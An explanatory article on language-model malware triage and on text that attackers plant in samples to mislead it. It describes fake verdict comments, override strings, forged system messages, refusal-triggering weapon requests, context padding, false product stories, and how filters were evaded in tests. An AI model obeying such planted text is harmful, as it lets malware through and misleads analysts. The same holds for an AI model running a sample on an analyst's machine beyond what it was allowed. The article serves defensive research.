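# Using language models and retrieval on malware samples without widening tool authority

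## What happens when a malware sample is given to a language model?

Malware analysis means finding out what a suspicious program does. Analysts call the file they examine a sample, whether or not it turns out to be malicious. In recent years they have given part of this work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. VirusTotal, a Google service that collects suspicious files from the public, began using them on short scripts in early 2023. Models now analyze material from whole compiled programs, and many can also operate the analyst's software. But much of what they read comes from the malware's author, who may have expected a language model to read it.

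### What analysts want to know

According to the security company CrowdStrike, a suspicious file raises four questions: is it malicious, what does it do, how can defenders stop it, and does it belong to a wider campaign? Analysts give the file a verdict, such as benign, suspicious or malicious. They also collect indicators of compromise, details that help defenders find the same infection elsewhere, such as a server address or a file's hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents).

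Nobody can fully analyze every file by hand. In *Reversing at Scale*, Quintero, Bennett and Tarter (2025) count more than two million samples a day at VirusTotal and estimate that even large operations fully examined fewer than 1% of new files by hand. Fully understanding one sample can take one to ten days, according to Apvrille and Nakov (2025) in *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI*. So the work starts with triage, a quick first sorting to select samples for closer study.

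The material given to the model comes from two kinds of examination. One of them, static analysis, looks at the file without running it. One tool extracts strings, which are runs of readable text such as error messages, file paths and web addresses. Another lists imports, the operating-system functions that the program uses, for instance to open a network connection. A disassembler turns machine code into assembly language, with one line per processor instruction, and a decompiler such as Ghidra or IDA Pro reconstructs something like source code. The reconstruction is rough. In *SoK*, a survey of 44 papers and 18 open-source projects, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) mention wrong data types and meaningless variable names such as "var1".

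Dynamic analysis runs the sample in an isolated machine called a sandbox and records the files it writes, the settings it changes and the servers it contacts. The log covers only what happened during that run. *Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes XLoader, a family of information-stealing malware that checks for signs of a virtual machine and may never run its malicious code if it finds them. XLoader also hides its real servers among dozens of decoys, so an analyst may not be able to tell which servers are real even when the log contains plenty of network traffic.

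### Why the model gets extracts

Most language models never receive the file itself. Raw bytes carry no explicit cues to meaning, so a model that reads them has to infer the program's structure from a sequence of numbers, which Hu and colleagues call particularly demanding. Decompiled code suits models better, despite its faults, because it resembles the source code they were trained on.

The other obstacle is length, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Quintero and colleagues found that the full decompiled code of an Apple program often exceeds even the largest context windows, and that processing it would be too slow and too expensive for a service of VirusTotal's size. Splitting the code into chunks gets around the limit, but Radey, West and Fawaz (2026) point out in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering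 Systems* that the model then misses connections between functions in different chunks.

Conventional tools process the file first, and the model reads their observations, meaning what a tool has extracted from the sample before anyone draws a conclusion. For example, r2ai, an extension that connects the disassembler Radare2 to a choice of models, sends the model assembly instructions, a list of functions and a list of strings, all as text.

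One exception is Bukhteyev, who exported everything IDA Pro had recovered from an XLoader sample and uploaded it to ChatGPT in an archive with the malware file. Even then, the model worked on the file indirectly, by writing Python scripts, running them in the provider's cloud and reading what they printed. An "upload" can also mean different things within one product. In Google's threat-intelligence service, uploading a file as context gives the model the file's text, while asking for an analysis runs the file in a sandbox (Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026, *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence*).

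### Three set-ups

An analyst can copy a function or a list of strings into a chat window and ask a question about it. The model can only answer. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the user as the model's hands, because the model proposes steps and the person carries them out. Apvrille and Nakov find the copying impractical because assembly language takes many lines to express very little. The direct mode of r2ai automates the copying by sending the current function's code with a prepared question. VirusTotal offers other software a similar exchange through a service it introduced in *Integrating Code Insight into Reverse Engineering Workflows* (2025). The service takes code and returns a description of what the code does.

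In a **fixed pipeline**, developers decide in advance which extracts the model receives, and software does the rest. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which writes short summaries of files for analysts, works this way on Apple programs. It collects the points where the program starts running, the main imports and exports, selected strings and summaries of some functions, and sends them to Google's Gemini model in a single call. The model cannot request another function or look anything up. Its influence comes from how people and other software use its summary.

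Quintero and colleagues tested the pipeline on 9,981 Apple programs that VirusTotal first received on one day in October 2025. Code Insight flagged 164 as malicious, while some 70 antivirus engines together flagged 67. Code Insight also helped to expose 30 false alarms by Microsoft's engine, which Microsoft then corrected. These figures come from Code Insight's maker. The team also reports that Code Insight raised a false alarm about a component of the Hopper decompiler. It accurately described the component as a program that keeps a channel open and takes commands over it, but wrongly called it malicious because the model had no information about the product the component belonged to.

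An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for software to do something, such as decompile a function. In r2ai's automatic mode, for example, the first request to the model contains standing instructions, basic facts about the file, the analyst's question and descriptions of four tools. One tool runs Radare2 commands, another runs programs on the analyst's machine, and the other two run Python and JavaScript scripts. The model replies with a tool call. Once the analyst approves the call, r2ai runs it and adds the output to the next request. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, or after a set number of rounds.

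An agent's tool authority is the set of actions that its tool calls can cause, together with the data and systems they can reach. During one analysis of Linux malware, Apvrille and Nakov saw the model request a debugging session that would have run the malware on the analyst's own computer. No attacker had influenced the request, and the analyst refused it. Radey and colleagues examined the code of existing agents and found that these agents commonly let the model run any command it chooses.

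Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A small program called an MCP server offers a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the input it expects. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the standard, describes these tools as "model-controlled". Cisco Talos, a threat-research group, connected Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to IDA Pro through MCP and asked it to work through an old malware sample of about 37 functions, starting from the entry point. The model carried out 161 tasks in 18 minutes, too many for an analyst to follow as closely as a single answer in a chat window.

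Project Ire, a Microsoft prototype, reverse-engineers a file with decompilers, sandboxes and other tools and classifies it as malicious or benign. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes how Ire stores each result in a "chain of evidence", which a separate tool can use to check the final report. In Microsoft's test on a public set of Windows drivers, 98% of the files Ire flagged were malicious (its precision), and it caught 83% of the malicious files (its recall). On a harder set of nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify, precision was 89% and recall was 26%, so Ire missed about three-quarters of the malware. According to Microsoft's project page, *Project Ire*, the system will ship inside the company's Defender organisation as Binary Analyzer.

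CrowdStrike's Malware Analysis Agent runs static and sandbox analysis in parallel, searches a repository of more than 8.5 billion files for ones related to the sample, and writes a report. It can then trigger countermeasures, such as isolating a computer or blocking a server. CrowdStrike says the agent does hours of work in minutes, and cites 100% detection in a 2025 evaluation by the research organisation MITRE. That score is for the company's whole platform, which includes the agent's technology.

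Ire's figures date from 2025, and agents have since become far more capable. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Intezer had agents rebuild source code for a TinyTurla-NG backdoor from the compiled program. BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of two programs, rated the rebuilt version 92.8% similar to the original. Intezer's researchers say this score describes the program's structure, and they checked the functions' behaviour separately.

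Any of the three set-ups can also use retrieval, which searches a document store, such as a collection of past reports, and adds what it finds to the model's input. Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra give the example of an analyst who submits the hash of a scrambled script. Google's service already has intelligence on the file, so the agent can identify it as a known backdoor, SELFDRIVE, before decoding it and extracting the address of the attacker's server. Retrieval saves the model from repeating work that others have done, but it also adds text from another author to the input.

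### One channel for instructions and data

Extracts from a malware sample always reach the model in the same stream of text as the analyst's request. According to Cisco Talos, an MCP client, the program in which the analyst types, combines tool descriptions, general instructions and the analyst's request in a single prompt. In later rounds, the prompt also includes the output of earlier commands, such as a full decompiled function or a list of strings. Wording anywhere in that text can bias the result. Cisco Talos left the word "malicious" out of its requests because the model treated every function as malicious when the prompt included it.

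Attackers can exploit this. Prompt injection is text written to act as an instruction to a model that reads it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only leaves text where the model will read it. A malware writer can likewise leave instructions in a sample for a model to read.

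Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a database runs text that a visitor types into a web form as a command. Engineers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never interprets that text as a command. A language model can't make that separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

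Developers mark the parts of a prompt with delimiters around untrusted text or with tags that show whether a passage comes from the user or from a tool. David C grants that these marks make an attack harder, but they are not a hard security boundary, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) provides experimental evidence as to why. It measured, inside models of four architectures, which role each passage of text appeared to have. The passage's style determined its apparent role, and the tags did not reliably separate one role from another. Text that sounds like an instruction from the user can therefore register as one, even inside a tag for tool output.

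### An invented sample

A made-up case helps to keep these ideas concrete. Suppose that an employee receives a small Windows program, PrintSync.exe, by email, and that the company's analysts want to know what it is. Its author has placed three pieces of text in it:

- "Component of Merrow Endpoint Guard", the name of a (fictional) security product
- "browser_credential_export_enabled", which reads like a setting for stealing saved passwords
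- a note to "the AI system analysing this file", asking it to fetch a certain web address for updated guidance before it completes its report

The analysts' tools work correctly. The string extractor lists all three texts. The import list shows functions for reading files and connecting to the internet, which many harmless programs also use. The decompiler recovers a function that passes the credential string to a logging routine, so the string appears again, this time within code. So far nobody has found code that opens a password store. All of this goes into the model's input below the analyst's question, "What does this program do?"

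In a chat, the note can at worst spoil the answer or persuade the analyst to visit the address. In a fixed pipeline, the product name might make the summary more likely to call the file benign, and the file might then not be examined more closely. An agent with a tool for fetching web pages could visit the address itself, which would tell the attacker that someone is examining the program and bring more text chosen by the attacker into the analysis. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites a real case, a macOS implant called Gaslight that carries fabricated system messages meant to steer an AI away from its analysis.

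Santos-Grueiro proposes that an analysis may use text from a sample as evidence but may not follow it as instructions. Most of the defences against these attacks rely on this rule. Deleting every suspicious string would be a poor alternative because strings are often an analyst's best leads. Applying the rule means tracking two facts separately for every observation, which tool recorded it and who controls its content. Both are part of the observation's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it was derived. For example, a trustworthy tool may correctly record that a program sent a message, even though the attacker chose every word of it. The record is good evidence that the program sent the message, but the message's text still has no authority over the analyst's tools.

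The presence of the name Merrow Endpoint Guard in PrintSync.exe is an observation. Saying that Merrow made the file is a claim, meaning a statement about what a sample is or does, and it needs evidence that the attacker could not simply type in, such as a valid digital signature. The credential string is a reason to search the code for password theft. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) tells analysts to ask whether the evidence for a claim is a string, code capable of the behaviour or the sample observed doing it. Here the only evidence is a string. The note to the AI is worth reporting because legitimate software seldom needs to contain text addressed to the systems that inspect it, and the web address in the note may prove to be an indicator of compromise. The analyst decides whether anyone should fetch that address.

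## What have attackers put in malware to mislead AI analysis?

Malware authors have been leaving text for language models in their programs since at least January 2025. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 such samples that Cisco Talos collected between then and July 2026, and sorts them into four malware families. That is a tiny number compared with VirusTotal's daily intake, although Talos finds only the kinds of text that its filters look for.

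Attackers can easily add the text without changing how the malware works. In a script, they can type it as a comment, a note in the source code that the computer skips when it runs the program. Compilers discard comments, so in a compiled program attackers have to store the text as a string instead.

In the attempts that researchers have described in detail, attackers tried to get a false verdict, make the model abandon its analysis, make it refuse the task, or fill its context window before it reached the malicious code. Attempts to get a false verdict came first, and a series of attempts to stop the analysis followed in 2026.

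### False verdicts

Fetterman names FRUITSHELL as the earliest case. It is a short script in PowerShell, a command language built into Windows, that connects to the attacker's server and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Two comment lines at the top, addressed to AI systems, describe the script as a harmless prime number generator that needs no analysis. Anyone who reads the code can see that it contains no such generator.

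Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four attackers. The scripts range from simple ones to an advanced collection that Talos calls ROZESHELL, and none is a variant of FRUITSHELL. These attackers evidently thought the comment was worth including, but their copying is weak evidence that it worked, because an attacker whose file gets past a scanner rarely learns why.

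The first public report of the technique concerned Skynet, a Windows program that an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a string in its compiled code intended to make a model forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply with a set phrase saying that it found no malware. The company's analysts gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, after checking that the models had no access to anything they could damage. Both models continued the analysis and did not follow the instructions in the string.

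That result covers one clumsily worded string and two models from April 2025, so it can't show how well a better attempt would work. Skynet may not have been a serious attack. The program looks unfinished because it sets up resources it never uses and prints the data it collects instead of sending it anywhere. Check Point Research could only guess at the author's motive, and suggested practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement.

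A package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, has a clearer purpose. Koi Security's *Two Years, 17K Downloads* describes eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, which imitates the name of a widely used programming tool and copies its documentation. Installing the package automatically runs a script that sends the attacker the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach*, version 1.2.1 also contained a string that described the package as legitimate and tested but had no function in the code.

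Koi Security's scanning software flagged the string, which drew attention to the package. The package has been downloaded nearly 17,000 times, but that doesn't show that the trick worked. Koi points out that vulnerability databases list only an earlier version, 1.1.6, so programmers who install the latest version get no warning from them.

Cloudflare hosts small programs called Workers for its customers and uses language models to look for malicious ones. Its *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers tried to manipulate this detection with instructions hidden in Workers scripts. Finding these scripts led the company's threat researchers to measure the effect of misleading comments in controlled tests.

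### An abandoned analysis

The macOS implant Gaslight, which somebody uploaded to VirusTotal in May 2026, contains a more elaborate deception. Unlike Skynet, it is capable malware. It gives its operators a command line on the victim's Mac and carries a script that steals browser data, command histories and a copy of the file where macOS stores passwords. *macOS.Gaslight*, an analysis by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, links the implant with high confidence to a cluster of malware aligned with North Korea.

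The Gaslight sample contains a 3.5-kilobyte block of text with 38 fake system messages. The block imitates the delimiters that a triage tool may put around untrusted text. A model may treat an imitation as the end of the untrusted text and the lines after it as messages from the tool.

Some of those lines are fake errors about an expired access token, a lack of memory, a full disk and operations that keep failing. Others are false warnings about injection vulnerabilities and problems flagged by static analysis. An agent has good reason to act on real messages like these, since further tool calls may be pointless when the disk is full. An attacker who fakes them doesn't need to tell the model to ignore its instructions, because giving up or cutting the report short is a sensible response if the model treats the errors as real.

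SentinelLABS infers this aim from the text and reports no test on a model or a working triage tool. At the time of its report, the static antivirus engines on VirusTotal did not detect the file. The fake messages are unlikely to explain this, because conventional engines look for known patterns and do not run the kind of analysis that such messages could stop.

### Refusals

Developers train language models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. An attacker can exploit this training by putting such a request in a malware sample. The trick works if the model reacts as though a user had made the request, even if it doesn't obey the attacker.

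According to SentinelLABS, leaked source code for the Shai-Hulud malware contained an "Anthropic Magic String" intended to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from analyzing it. Shai-Hulud steals programmers' credentials and uses them to spread through public package registries. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) reports that what appeared to be the malware's complete source code turned up on GitHub on 12 May 2026, signed by a group called TeamPCP.

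OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* seems to place the string elsewhere, in a repository of a GitHub account that the company suspects of ties to TeamPCP. OX says the string was meant to keep Claude Code from analyzing the account's profile. If that is right, the string was not part of the malware.

Hades, one of several waves of Shai-Hulud, carried text aimed at AI scanners. On 8 June 2026 researchers found malicious code in ensmallen, a popular Python package for machine learning, and in a series of related packages for biologists. When a programmer imports an infected package, hidden code downloads Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and uses it to run a file that steals passwords and access keys. The file opens with a long comment, which Bun skips, followed by the real code in scrambled form.

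StepSecurity and Socket, which both look for attacks on software packages, describe the comment differently. StepSecurity reports that it instructs a model to ignore the code below, classify the package as verified and clean, and write a favourable report. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes fake system instructions together with content that triggers safety policies. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* identifies that content as a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. Both descriptions could be accurate. If the comment contained both elements, one model might follow the instructions and call the package clean, while a more cautious one might refuse to continue the analysis.

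The comment's position also matters because some scanners feed the beginning of a file to a model, which may stop or classify the file before reaching the malware. Socket considers this a practical trick against naive systems that use a language model first, but "not a magical bypass". Conventional methods still work, such as matching known patterns or unscrambling the code.

Socket's AI scanner flagged langchain-core-mcp, a package from the same campaign. That package doesn't include the JavaScript file containing the comment, so the detection doesn't show that the trick fails. Zscaler, another security company, compared Hades with two other waves of Shai-Hulud and listed prompt injection only for Hades.

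By the end of August 2026, the security company ESET had found a much simpler version, which it named GuardBreaker. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used it against a target in Ukraine. The attackers wrote a request for help with building a nuclear weapon as a comment in a script in VBScript, an old Windows scripting language. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that brings in further malware. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026), the group typically attacks the transport and energy sectors and has handed targets over to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

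ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. The group also checked for signs of analysis tools such as IDA in other recent attacks, which supports this reading. It is unknown whether any scanner stopped at the comment.

A refusal can help an attacker as much as a wrong verdict. Suppose that PrintSync.exe, the invented sample, contained a similar request and the model declined to describe the file. If the pipeline blocks only files that the model labels malicious, PrintSync.exe gets through, as it would after a benign verdict. If the pipeline sends the file to an analyst, the company loses the time that the model should have saved, and an attacker who adds the same comment to hundreds of files can create a long queue.

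A refusal is also harder to check than a false statement. An analyst can compare FRUITSHELL's story about prime numbers with the code, but a refusal contains no claim about the file to check. It may look like ordinary caution, because models sometimes decline legitimate security work. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* warns that an adversary can derail an investigation by triggering a model's guardrails, by accident or on purpose, and argues that organisations should be able to choose their own guardrails.

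A request for a nuclear weapon is very odd in a script, so an analyst who learns that it made the model refuse has a strong reason to look closer. ESET therefore advises further checks when a model gives no answer.

### Exhausted context

ESET also mentions an npm package whose main file repeats a stock phrase of chatbot flattery tens of thousands of times before the malicious script begins. ESET credits the discovery only to "researchers". The repetition takes up space in the model's context window. At five tokens per copy, for example, 40,000 copies would take 200,000 tokens. A tool with a smaller limit has to shorten the file, split it or abandon the analysis. If it keeps only the beginning, the model may report nothing malicious because the script was not in its input.

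This attack needs no instructions, so it would also work on a model that never obeyed text from a sample. Simple tools handle it more easily, because a program that searches for suspicious functions can read the whole file with little computation, and 40,000 copies of one phrase are easy to spot. But an attacker can choose less obvious padding. In Cloudflare's tests, a very large amount of ordinary library code hid a few malicious lines better than misleading comments did. ESET warns that an attacker can also structure a file so awkwardly that the analysis tool reads only part of it.

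### Attempts and effects

Defenders can search for any text that a model can read. Fetterman argues that such text must always be plain, so defenders can always detect it. The npm package that Koi's software flagged is a good example. But detection also depends on recognising that the text is meant to mislead a model, and some of it is less obvious than an order to ignore previous instructions. Many legitimate programs contain messages about full disks and expired tokens, so a search for Gaslight's wording alone could raise false alarms.

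The attackers in these cases tried to change or prevent the model's answer. As far as the reports show, none of them tried to make an analyst's agent use its tools, whereas the note in PrintSync.exe includes a request to fetch a web page. ESET expects that attackers could exploit an agent's tools, for instance by hijacking its calls to an unpacking program to deliver and run malware.

The closest example is Hades, although this malware targets programmers. StepSecurity found that it searches an infected computer for the configuration files of 14 AI tools, including Claude, Codex and Copilot. It then adds instructions or commands to those files so that the malware runs when a programmer opens an affected project with an AI assistant. An analyst who opened such a project with a coding agent might also start the malware.

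Most of these reports describe what an attacker tried but don't identify any scanner in everyday use that the text fooled. To show that an attempt worked, a company would need its scanner's record of the file, and ideally a second run on the same file with the text removed. Attackers usually can't see these records, and companies have little reason to publish their failures.

The lack of confirmed successes is only weak evidence that the attacks fail, because the public cases are the ones somebody noticed. When a deception succeeds, the file keeps its benign label and may never reach a person who would report it. Crude attempts like Skynet are probably overrepresented among public cases for the same reason. Skynet's failure on two models is also weak evidence that later techniques fail. In the tests that Fetterman reports, the best of these steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in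 about 35% of runs.

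## How well do these attacks work in controlled tests?

In a controlled test, researchers know what a program does and can show a model the same program with and without the misleading text. They can then tell whether the text changed the model's answer, which is rarely possible with attacks found in the wild. The tests published in 2026 cover both kinds of text in PrintSync.exe: direct orders, like its note to the AI, and false suggestions about the file, like its product name.

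The success rates run from zero to 100%, depending on the model, the text, the task and what the researchers count as a success.

### Hidden instructions in compiled programs

Compilers usually discard any string that the program never uses. Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026), in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, therefore wrote small programs that use the planted string when they run, so the compiler keeps it. When Ghidra decompiles the function that uses the string, the text appears in the reconstructed code. GhidraMCP, an MCP server that lets a model operate Ghidra, returns this code as the result of a tool call. Cline, the software that manages the agent, then adds the result to the conversation record, which it sends to the model with every request.

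The planted text imitates that record to make it look as if the model has already noticed a fault in the decompiler's output, called the tool again and received different code. That code comes from another program. If the deception works, the model analyzes it and reports what it does. Gaslight's fake error messages gave a model reasons to stop, whereas this text also supplies a ready-made wrong answer.

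The researchers used a genetic algorithm to find wording that worked. It tries many versions of the text, keeps those that make the desired answer most probable, and then mixes and varies them. The search requires the model's probabilities for each possible next token. The researchers ran it on Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough for a single graphics processor.

The researchers made four harmless programs. One prints "Hello, World!", but the agent reported that it prints the first ten Fibonacci numbers. Another checks whether a certain file exists and creates it if it doesn't, but the agent described it as adding two numbers. The agent also mistook a simple sum for a comparison of temperatures, and a factorial calculation for an average. The same four files then fooled GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, although the researchers had not run their search on that model.

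An extra tool is of little use if the model explains away what the tool finds. GPT-OSS-120B ran an extra tool that lists the text a program prints, which gave it evidence that could have exposed the trick. It included "Hello, World!" in its report but still concluded that the program prints Fibonacci numbers. In another case, it explained the text left over from the real program as reused older code.

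Four programs are too few to estimate a success rate, and all of them are far simpler than real malware. The search also selected wording because it worked on Qwen3-8B, so the results on that model partly reflect that selection. Ghidra cuts off strings after 2,048 characters, which limits how much fake code one string can hold. The researchers add that a human analyst would easily notice such a long, superfluous string.

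Santos-Grueiro tested a stronger model, GPT-5.5, along with DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model examined 20 harmless programs, each in a clean version and in a version containing text that pushed the model towards an unsafe action. When the program's text was mixed into the rest of the prompt, the models proposed that action in 35 of 40 cases, so each model did so for at least 15 of its 20 programs. They proposed it in none of the 40 clean cases. Marking the text as data reduced the total to 15 of 40, and other controls would still have to stop those.

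Two other experiments in the same work found much weaker effects. In one, the two models read the output of Ghidra and two similar tools for 16 new programs. The planted text reached them in all 32 sessions, but neither model ever proposed the unsafe action. The other, an exploratory experiment with four models, tested several kinds of deception. Without safeguards, the models accepted the planted instruction or claim in 38 of 480 cases (7.9%). The experiments used different programs, prompts and tasks, so it is unclear why their results differed. A team can't rely on either the 35 in 40 or the zero in 32 to predict how its own agent will behave.

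### Filters for planted text

A program that can recognise planted text can remove it or stop the analysis before the model reads it. Crawford and McClure (2026) built two such filters in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* and tested them on 20 new attacks made with the same kind of search.

The simpler filter looks for text between angle brackets, because the attacks used them to imitate the conversation record. When Crawford and McClure replaced them with square brackets, the filter found none of the 20 attacks. The change weakened the attacks, reducing the number that fooled Qwen3-8B from 20 to 8 and the number that fooled GPT-OSS-120B from 13 to 10. Half of the altered attacks therefore still got past both the filter and the larger model. A language model can recognise many variations of a marker that a filter misses because its author did not anticipate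 them.

The other filter is a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is to contain an attack. It passes the text through a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and feeds the model's internal representation of the text to a neural network. The researchers trained this network on tool output from harmless programs and from programs with planted text. It flagged all 20 attacks in the lists of strings, whichever brackets they used. In decompiled code it did worse, flagging 15 of 24 functions that contained planted text. (Four of the 20 programs had two such functions.)

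Checking only the list of strings can miss attacks, because some strings appear in Ghidra's decompiled code but not in its string list. When Crawford and McClure used such strings, the classifier flagged none of the 20 lists, and 18 of the attacks fooled the model. A filter therefore has to examine every tool result that the model will read.

An attacker can also adapt to the filter. The researchers changed their search to favour wording that fooled the model and looked harmless to the classifier. When the classifier checked decompiled code, the search found a successful attack for 13 of the 20 programs. Their results for attacks adapted to the string lists are contradictory. One passage reports success on all 20 programs, while another reports that no setting produced text the classifier accepted.

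The search that produced the 13 successes required access to the classifier's scores. A company could make this search harder by keeping its filter private and limiting how often outsiders may query it. These measures would not help against an attacker who happens to choose wording unlike anything in the training data.

On a separate set of test texts, the classifier missed no attacks, but one in six of its alarms was false. These rates are rough estimates, since they match a test set of just 41 texts, five of them with attacks. The harmless examples came from collections of simple C programs for beginners. Commercial software contains much odder text, including templates and error messages that may look like parts of a conversation with a model.

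Even a filter that wrongly flagged only one file in a thousand would raise 2,000 false alarms a day at a service that receives two million files daily. Cisco Talos, by comparison, collected 84 samples containing text meant for AI systems in about a year and a half. A flag is a good reason to look at a file more closely, but automatically deleting the flagged text would sometimes remove evidence about a harmless program.

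These filters look for text that imitates part of the model's conversation, so text that reads like ordinary product documentation gives them much less to detect.

### A false story without commands

Security products do many of the things that malware does. They may record the screen, watch other programs and start whenever the computer starts. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) exploited this resemblance in *ALIBI*. They took finished malware and added text that presents it as part of a real security product and gives innocent reasons for its suspicious features. They also changed details such as the version number to fit the story.

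The program never runs the added text, and its code and imports stay the same. The evidence against the file remains visible, and the attack works by changing how the model interprets it. The line "Component of Merrow Endpoint Guard" in PrintSync.exe is a very short example of this deception.

Choi and colleagues used 50 malicious Windows programs and 40 malicious Linux ones from MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection. Their software extracted each file's imports, strings and other details and sent them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. The extracts contained no decompiled code, so the models could not check the story against the code. Each model answered once per file, giving a verdict of benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers fixed the text in advance and did not revise it after seeing a model's answers.

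They measured success in two ways:

- **Strict success** is the share of samples first called malicious that the model calls benign after the attack.
- **Soft success** is the share of the same samples that receive any verdict other than malicious after the attack.

Suppose a model labels ten samples malicious. After the attack, it labels three of them benign, two suspicious and five malicious. Strict success is then 30% and soft success is 50%. Soft success matters because analysts often work through files in order of severity, so a file marked suspicious may wait longer than one marked malicious.

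Before the attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 35 of the 50 Windows malware samples malicious and gave the other 15 a milder verdict. After the researchers added the story, it called 30 of the 35 benign. In a separate test, they added text explicitly telling the model to override its instructions. None of the 35 verdicts changed to benign, so adding just any text to a file was evidently not enough. Skynet's explicit instructions had also failed.

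The other two models never called a sample benign after the attack, but they often gave a verdict milder than malicious:

| Samples | Model | Benign after the attack | Any verdict other than malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 Windows | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 (86%) | 31 (89%) |
| 35 Windows | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 (71%) |
| 35 Windows | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 (43%) |
| 40 Linux | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 (40%) | 18 (45%) |
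| 40 Linux | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 1 (3%) |
| 40 Linux | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 3 (8%) |

The researchers counted all 40 Linux samples, instead of only those that Gemini first called malicious, so the two sets of percentages are not strictly comparable.

#### Why the story worked

Choi and colleagues compared three stories on Gemini without adjusting the file's other details. A story that the file was a harmless academic sample changed 14 of the 35 verdicts to benign. A story about authorised security testing changed 18, and one about a security product testing itself changed 29. Unlike the academic story, the security-product story includes a reason for the functions that make the file look malicious.

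The Linux results support this explanation, although the two sets of samples also differ in other ways. The story was less effective on the Linux samples, many of which resemble the botnet programs that take over routers and other small devices. A security product has little reason to look like one of those programs.

A poorly made story can help the defender. In small pilot tests, contradictions between the story and the file led the model to conclude that the file was posing as something else. When Claude kept its malicious verdict, it often made a similar argument. It noted that legitimate products rarely contain text excusing their behaviour to reverse engineers, and it compared the file's imports with what the named product would need.

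The modifications also affected Windows Defender, a conventional scanner. It detected 39 of the 50 original Windows samples but missed 10 of those 39 after they were modified. Defender doesn't process the story as a language model does, and the researchers attribute the misses to changes in the file features that it matches against known malware.

#### Which milder verdicts did the attack cause?

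The figures for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 need careful interpretation because the study uses Gemini's original verdicts as the baseline for all three models. The 35 Windows samples are the ones Gemini called malicious before the attack. If GPT-5.5 Pro called a sample suspicious both before and after the attack, the study counts a soft success even though the verdict didn't change.

Choi and colleagues' comparison of confidence scores lists nine samples that GPT called suspicious both before and after the attack. It's unclear from the paper how many of the nine are among the 35. If all of them are, the attack can account for at most 16 of GPT's 25 milder verdicts. The comparison lists only one such sample for Claude, so its figure of 15 is less in doubt.

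Verdicts also vary without an attack. *MARS* (Choi, 2026), a later study by *ALIBI*'s first author, gave three other models the same evidence ten times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same verdict every time for only 5 of 15 malicious Windows programs, GLM-5.2 for 6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 13. Because *ALIBI* compared single answers, a model whose verdict varies between "malicious" and "suspicious" can produce an apparent soft success by chance.

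Gemini's verdict changed from malicious to benign in 30 of 35 cases, which is hard to explain by chance, especially since the explicit override text produced no such change. The evidence that the story affected the other two models is weaker, but it includes more than the disputed count. Among samples that each model called malicious both before and after the attack, average confidence fell by 0.074 for GPT and 0.019 for Claude. Both changes were statistically significant, though Claude's is too small to matter much to an analyst.

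### A more sceptical prompt

Choi and colleagues then warned Gemini in a new prompt that an attacker controls the file's strings, section names and metadata, and told it to check any claim a file makes about itself. The prompt did not mention false stories. They ran the old and new prompts at the same time on the 35 Windows samples, all with the ALIBI story added.

With the old prompt, Gemini classified 29 of the 35 malware samples as benign, one fewer than in the main experiment. The new prompt reduced that number to 15, and no sample changed from another verdict to benign. The number of verdicts other than malicious fell from 31 to 22. This is a large improvement for a change of a few sentences, but 43% of the malware still received a benign verdict.

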